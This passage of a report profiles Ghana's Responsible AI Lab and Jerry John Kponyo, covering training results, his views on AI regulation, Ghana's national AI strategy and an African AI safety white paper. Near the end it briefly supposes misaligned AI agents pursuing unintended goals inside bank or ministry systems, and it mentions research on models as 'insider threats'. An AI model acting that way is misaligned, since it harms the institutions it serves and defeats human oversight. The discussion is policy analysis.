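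### Students, short courses and schools

RAIL's firmest results are in training. Amina Salifu, Albert Dede, Julius Adinkra and Matthew Cobbinah studied for doctorates in computer engineering at KNUST with GIZ's sponsorship. They were due to graduate in November 2025, and RAIL has since announced that all four earned their degrees. The lab was founded to ease a shortage of AI specialists, so producing four new doctorates in under four years is an achievement.

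RAIL's student numbers are harder to compare with those for the whole AI4D programme. FCDO counted 19 graduate students and postgraduates supported across AI4D in the year to March 2025, nearly twice its target. In January 2025, RAIL alone counted 14 doctoral and master's students. Either RAIL trained most of the programme's students, or its total includes people supported by other funders, such as GIZ.

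RAIL also runs shorter courses. In April 2025 Akogo led a session on turning AI research into products, according to the lab. In November 2026 RAIL organised KNUST's winter school on AI in health, which brought together students, researchers and health workers from Ghana and France. Its subjects included stroke, rare diseases, vaccine discovery and public health in a changing climate, according to Ghana MMA. The school is part of Africa Forward AI Clusters, a programme linking French institutions with universities in six African countries.

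IDRC had asked the lab to focus on women. Rita Udor, then RAIL's gender and inclusivity officer, warned in 2023 that AI was likely to widen inequality in farming, and said the lab considered gender from data collection onwards. Women made up only seven of the 19 students FCDO counted across AI4D. FCDO also recorded no datasets on gender or disability in the programme that year, though it had set no target for either. The lack of disability datasets matters for RAIL because it is building tools for deaf and blind people.

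Some of the lab's work with women starts at school. Kponyo told MyJoyOnline that AI4SD was using robotics clubs in senior high schools to draw more women into technology. RAIL says it held its first robotics challenge at KNUST in February 2025. RAIL would have to track the pupils for years to learn whether they go on to study engineering.

### How far the work has reached users

FCDO reported that 1,100 people had benefited from AI4D in the year to March 2025 and attributed all of them to a separate network on sexual, reproductive and maternal health. The one innovation it counted as having reached scale belonged to Jacaranda Health, another grantee. FCDO praised RAIL mainly for its datasets, its policy work and the French grant for AI4SD, which it took as a sign that others increasingly saw AI4D's partners as effective. The grant shows that a funder has confidence in the lab, but not that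 farmers have lost less of their crops.

Those figures are more than a year old, and some of RAIL's tools may have advanced since. Kponyo told Kakraba that "our impact is measured by how we transform lives". In the same interview, he said that RAIL needed to work with institutions such as the Ghana Health Service to extend the reach of its health tools, which suggests that the tools were not yet in routine use in Ghana's public hospitals.

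## Kponyo's views and his part in AI policy

Kponyo wants African governments to embrace AI, but he has been wary of letting them regulate it. At the first Africa AI conference in Kigali, apparently in 2023, he responded to a motion in Ghana's Parliament to regulate the technology. According to MyJoyOnline, he said regulators first needed "a very good understanding of what we seek to regulate", from planning a system to releasing it. He feared that an outside body would stifle creativity and said, "I will prefer we self-regulate." He expected developers to apply responsible principles at every stage, using frameworks such as RAIL's.

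He took a firmer line on privacy. After touring RAIL's satellite labs in late 2023, he said that users' privacy "must be protected to ensure trust and reduce harm", MyJoyOnline reported. He was responding to a finding that 36 of 55 African countries had data protection laws and that only 24 of those had agencies to enforce them. Developers in the other 31 countries were largely regulating themselves on privacy, and Kponyo evidently did not think that was enough.

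At the Black in AI workshop in New Orleans in late 2023, Kponyo warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor. According to MyJoyOnline, he asked developers to put the public good before profit and to look for ways to cut costs without making their systems less reliable.

Kponyo told members of Parliament's communications committee that AI should be a national priority, at a residential course that Ghana's Data Protection Commission ran with GIZ. He called for an "AI-driven economy" and said that a national strategy, an AI council, laboratories and innovation hubs would be crucial, MyJoyOnline reported. These legislators would probably examine any AI bill, so the course was also a practical way to help them understand AI before regulating it.

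By 2025 Kponyo was talking more about limits. "We cannot approach AI as a black box," he told a UN science and technology forum that year (Responsible AI Lab, *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo Advocates for Responsible and Inclusive AI*, 2025). He said developers should involve users from the design stage. At a Tech in Ghana event in Kumasi, he said AI could add at least $20 billion to Ghana's GDP but "can go very wrong", so "guardrails must be in place" when people deploy it (Responsible AI Lab, *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo Champions Responsible AI at Tech in Ghana Event*).

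### Understanding before regulating

Kponyo's Kigali argument is strongest for technical rules. A model's bias often comes from its training data, so a regulator who examines only the finished product may find the problem late and have no records to trace it. Clumsy rules could also hurt small Ghanaian developers more than foreign companies, which can afford lawyers.

But public bodies adopt AI without waiting for regulators to understand it. In February 2026, before Ghana had launched its national AI strategy, the Ghana Revenue Authority began using Publican AI at Tema Port. The software compares import declarations with global trade databases and flags anomalies before the goods clear customs. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that customs revenue rose from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis within weeks. An importer flagged by mistake needs a way to appeal, and Parliament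 could guarantee one without knowing how the model was trained. "Understand first" is good advice for technical standards, but applying it to basic rights such as appeal, privacy and human review would delay protection.

Self-regulation is harder to defend. Developers gain from releasing a product, but any harm may fall on other people, and RAIL's own FACETS scores depend on developers' answers about their own work. Not all companies see rules as an obstacle. After the strategy's launch, Ghana's main American business group pressed the government for clearer rules, according to News Ghana's *AmCham Presses For Clearer AI Rules, Minister Wants Results*.

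Kponyo called for oversight both before and after his Kigali speech, so he did not simply change his mind. In March 2022 he asked for a National AI Advisory Expert Group and a mechanism to oversee implementation. That mechanism would have supervised the government's plans, not developers, so it was compatible with self-regulation. In April 2025, according to KNUST, he announced plans for a Responsible AI Office that would ensure compliance with ethical standards. That office sounds much more like the outside body he had feared. Perhaps he trusted an office that Ghanaian experts had helped to design, but KNUST reports no explanation from him.

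### His part in the national strategy

Kponyo made his 2022 request at an expert consultation on ethical principles for AI. He warned that Ghana lacked a clear strategy, skilled people and good data infrastructure. The communications ministry began its own consultations on a strategy the same month. By October it had held four workshops with public bodies, and its team interviewed about 40 experts.

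A full draft, the *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023) from Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation, followed a year later. The ministry credited The Future Society, a policy organisation, with facilitating the work. The acknowledgements list RAIL among more than 20 organisations outside government that took part in consultations and interviews.

Kponyo became much more prominent after Ghana changed government. In April 2025 he presented the draft strategy at a national consultation and called the task "a sacred duty". The consultation was part of the policy work that FCDO helped to fund. At a second meeting, in Kumasi, he proposed an "AI-ready Ghana" education programme and announced the Responsible AI Office. At a third, legal experts warned about bias and unregulated use, and he assured them that the plan would respect constitutional values and keep humans in charge.

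Both of Kponyo's Kumasi proposals were already in the 2023 draft, which recommended an "AI Ready Ghana" programme and a Responsible AI Office that the government was to establish within a year. He may have suggested them during the earlier consultations, but his 2025 speeches don't show that he did.

He also said in April 2025 that the strategy was on track for approval. It was still a draft in late July, when UNDP (2025) reported that the government was preparing to submit it to Parliament. The communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, announced Cabinet approval in February 2026, according to Citi Newsroom (2026). President John Dramani Mahama launched the strategy in Accra on 24 April, according to the Ministry of Communication's *Ghana launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026).

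KNUST's profile calls Kponyo "a consistent intellectual force" behind Ghana's national AI strategy, while FCDO's review of AI4D says only that he contributed. The official text, *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Ministry of Communication, 2025), uses the phrase "driving force" for the government. But it names RAIL as a facilitator, alongside The Future Society and the Ghanaian company MinoHealth, so the lab's role had grown since 2023. At the launch, iAfrica listed RAIL among several supporters, including GIZ, FCDO and two UN agencies.

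Based on the record, Kponyo can be called a leading advocate and presenter of the 2025 revision, which his lab helped to produce, but there is no evidence there that he originated its main proposals. The final version adds AI training for disabled people and stronger measures for women. He has championed both causes, but other contributors could have asked for these additions too.

### What the strategy says about safety and oversight

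The ministry's chapter on risks covers biased and opaque systems, privacy breaches, deepfakes, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses. It does not discuss AI systems that escape human control. Yet the ministry wants a private Ghanaian laboratory to compete globally in artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It plans to train at least 10,000 researchers by 2033 who can improve the underlying algorithms, and to increase national computing capacity ten-thousandfold between 2027 and 2035. Those ambitions give Ghana good reason to plan for the risks of advanced systems as well.

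For oversight, the ministry upgraded the proposed office to a Responsible AI Authority. It would be independent, coordinate the strategy across government and check progress every quarter. The Data Protection Commission could host the authority at first, and after a three-year evaluation the authority might become a full commission. But it would have to promote AI as well as oversee it, and its listed duties include no power to inspect a system, stop its use or fine its owner.

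Such powers may come from a separate law. The draft *Emerging Technologies Bill, 2025* (Ghana's Ministry of Communication, 2025) has clauses on human oversight, security, redress and enforcement, but it would create another body, the Emerging Technologies Agency. Appiah (2025) reported in November 2025 that the ministry expected to put the bill before Parliament in 2026.

Other bills could complicate the arrangement further. According to News Ghana's *Ghana Faces Regulatory Coordination Challenges in AI Framework*, one bill would let the Cyber Security Authority certify AI systems, and policy observers worry about the overlap. The government also plans a new data protection law. Ghana News Agency's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that George defended strong data governance by calling trust a form of "economic infrastructure". Kponyo had similarly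 argued that privacy would encourage innovation. Unless the government divides the work clearly, developers could face several regulators and the public might not know which one to complain to.

MyJoyOnline reported that, at the launch, Mahama still spoke of the Responsible AI Office as something the government had to establish. There is no public sign that it has opened since. If the one-year deadline runs from the launch, the government has until April 2027.

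The government has made other promises in the meantime. In July 2026 it committed to a ten-year delivery plan with annual milestones, according to B&FT's *Nat’l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026). In October George outlined a $270 million investment, of which $250 million was for infrastructure and computing and $20 million was to start a national AI fund, according to Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026). In its strategy, the government promised 5 billion cedis for the fund's first five years. That is about $450 million at the exchange rate implied by iAfrica's launch report, so the $20 million would cover less than 5% of it.

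George also disclosed that analysts in ministers' offices had been entering classified material into ChatGPT and Claude. The strategy's remedy is GhanaChat, a language model for government use, but it would take time to build. *Ghana's AI Strategy Needs a Human Decision Ledger Before It Scales* (2026), an opinion article in The Ghanaian Chronicle, proposes the simpler safeguard of showing who is responsible whenever AI shapes an important decision. Ministries could do this without waiting for the new authority or a new law.

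### Two academic critiques

In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI* (August 2026), Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues examined how the strategy treats schools. They praised its attention to AI literacy, rural areas and local languages. But they found the strategy, which aims to make one million young people "AI-ready", much stronger on preparing a workforce than on what should happen in classrooms. They argue that it gives too little guidance on training new teachers, setting assessments when pupils can use AI, teaching in several languages and protecting children. Schools could therefore be unsure whether pupils may use chatbots for homework.

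Nyaaba's team analysed a policy document, so their findings concern the government's plans, not current practice in schools. The education ministry could still write the missing rules. The consultation record helps explain the gap. The ministry thanked more than 40 expert contributors, whom it described as mainly entrepreneurs, engineers, policymakers and traditional leaders. Kponyo's principle that developers should involve users from the design stage would have given teachers a larger role.

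The critique also faults the document itself for using pictures that look AI-generated without disclosing their source, and for stating its mission and vision inconsistently. One version of the mission includes AGI and another omits it. The vision statement under the heading "Ghana 2035" gives the date as 2033, evidently left over from the earlier draft.

Isaac Wiafe, a professor of information technology at the University of Ghana, argued in his inaugural lecture that AI would have little value for Ghana unless people designed it to solve local problems, according to the university's *AI Must Serve Ghana’s Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*, published in July 2026. The lecture's title, "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana", overstates his position. He wanted investment in Ghanaian data, skills and shared computing, and more research led by universities. Kponyo has made the same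 case for local data and talent, and both men judge AI by what it does for ordinary people.

Kponyo and Wiafe differ on where to begin. Kponyo urges the country to commit to an AI-driven economy, and treats public doubt mainly as a barrier that developers can overcome by demonstrating benefits. Wiafe thinks Ghana should worry less about how fast it adopts AI and more about whether the technology meets its needs. For example, he said that a model may predict a flood correctly, but people are safer only if officials act in time and residents change their behaviour. His studies of minibus drivers, hairdressers, food vendors and other informal workers found that many had heard of AI but very few understood how it could help their businesses. Kponyo might answer that this calls for more training, but that answer fits the flood example less well, because better AI skills would not make a slow government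 department respond faster.

### An African agenda for AI safety

Kponyo's most substantial publication on safety policy is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), a white paper from August 2025 that he wrote with 24 others. The authors include four from KNUST and Matthew Smith, the IDRC official who had helped find funding for RAIL. The two lead authors work at the Global Center on AI Governance. Because the paper has so many authors, no single claim in it can safely be treated as Kponyo's own.

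The paper defines AI safety as a field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks" of the most advanced models. This definition goes well beyond preventing technical failures and includes harms that African governments already face. Those governments must still decide whether to address electronic waste or election deepfakes first.

Segun's group sorts the risks into three classes, following the *International AI Safety Report 2025*:

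- **Malicious use** is deliberate harm. In Ghana, fraudsters have used deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams, and OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing the presidential election.
- **Malfunction** covers unreliable or biased systems. One study of commercial face analysis software found that it got 34.7% of dark-skinned women wrong, but only 0.8% of light-skinned men.
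- **Systemic risks** come from the wider effects of AI on society. Automation could threaten Ghana's outsourcing industry, which contributes about $200 million to the economy, and discarded hardware could add to the waste at Agbogbloshie in Accra.

The paper's main statistic comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center also produces. Of 41 African countries assessed, 11 (26.8%) showed evidence of any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability. Just one government policy, government action or outside initiative was enough to count. Only Kenya had evidence of all three. The researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure was already old when the paper appeared and excludes later work, including South Africa's 2024 policy framework.

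Segun and colleagues make five proposals. They want governments to base AI policy on human rights, with particular protection for the most vulnerable, and to improve public understanding of AI. They propose an African AI Safety Institute to test local models, study risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign ones. A warning system would detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, and tests in at least 25 African languages would support it. Finally, the African Union would hold an annual safety forum, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, where countries could also negotiate jointly with technology companies.

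### Armed groups and misaligned models

The paper has a passage headed "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control", where "control" mostly means human control of weapons. It discusses drones that may kill civilians, armed groups that might seize military AI, and private contractors such as Wagner. It says very little about misaligned models, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. One footnote defines alignment. Another cites Anthropic's research on AI models as "insider threats", but only to support a point about the limits of language models in education.

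There is a reasonable case for these priorities. Armed groups already attack bases in Nigeria and Mali, and extremists use AI for propaganda. African governments can act on arms trafficking and disinformation but have little influence over how American and Chinese companies train their models. By one estimate in the paper, the continent hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so its researchers would struggle to test the largest systems. Focusing on harms that others neglect may be the best use of a small budget.

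The case against starts from a problem the paper itself raises, dependence on foreign models. A country that relies on them also imports their faults and has less power to get those faults fixed. Segun's group describes AI agents that can plan and carry out complex tasks on their own, but treats them chiefly as a threat to jobs. An agent with access to a bank's or ministry's computers could do serious damage by pursuing the wrong goal, even with no terrorist involved. Officials in Ghana already use foreign chatbots for sensitive work. African governments need people who can judge whether a system is safe to connect to public services, even if they don't lead alignment research. The proposed institute could do this if it tested for misaligned behaviour as well as bias and disinformation.

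The nearest thing to that institute so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. Its funders, IDRC and FCDO, announced it around the G20 ministerial meetings of September and October 2025, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. The Global Center on AI Governance helps lead the hub, which belongs to the network of AI4D laboratories that RAIL coordinates. People from IDRC, the Global Center and the University of Cape Town helped write the paper, so the hub is not evidence that the paper persuaded outsiders. The hub was also announced soon after the paper came out, which suggests that planning for it had begun before publication.

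The hub's stated purpose is to represent African priorities in global debates and to support peace and democratic resilience. IDRC's announcement doesn't mention testing advanced models, buying the computing power to do so, the 25-language tests or the African Union forum. It does announce a separate alliance, with more than CAD 5 million, to study which AI tools work in poorer countries and who benefits from them.
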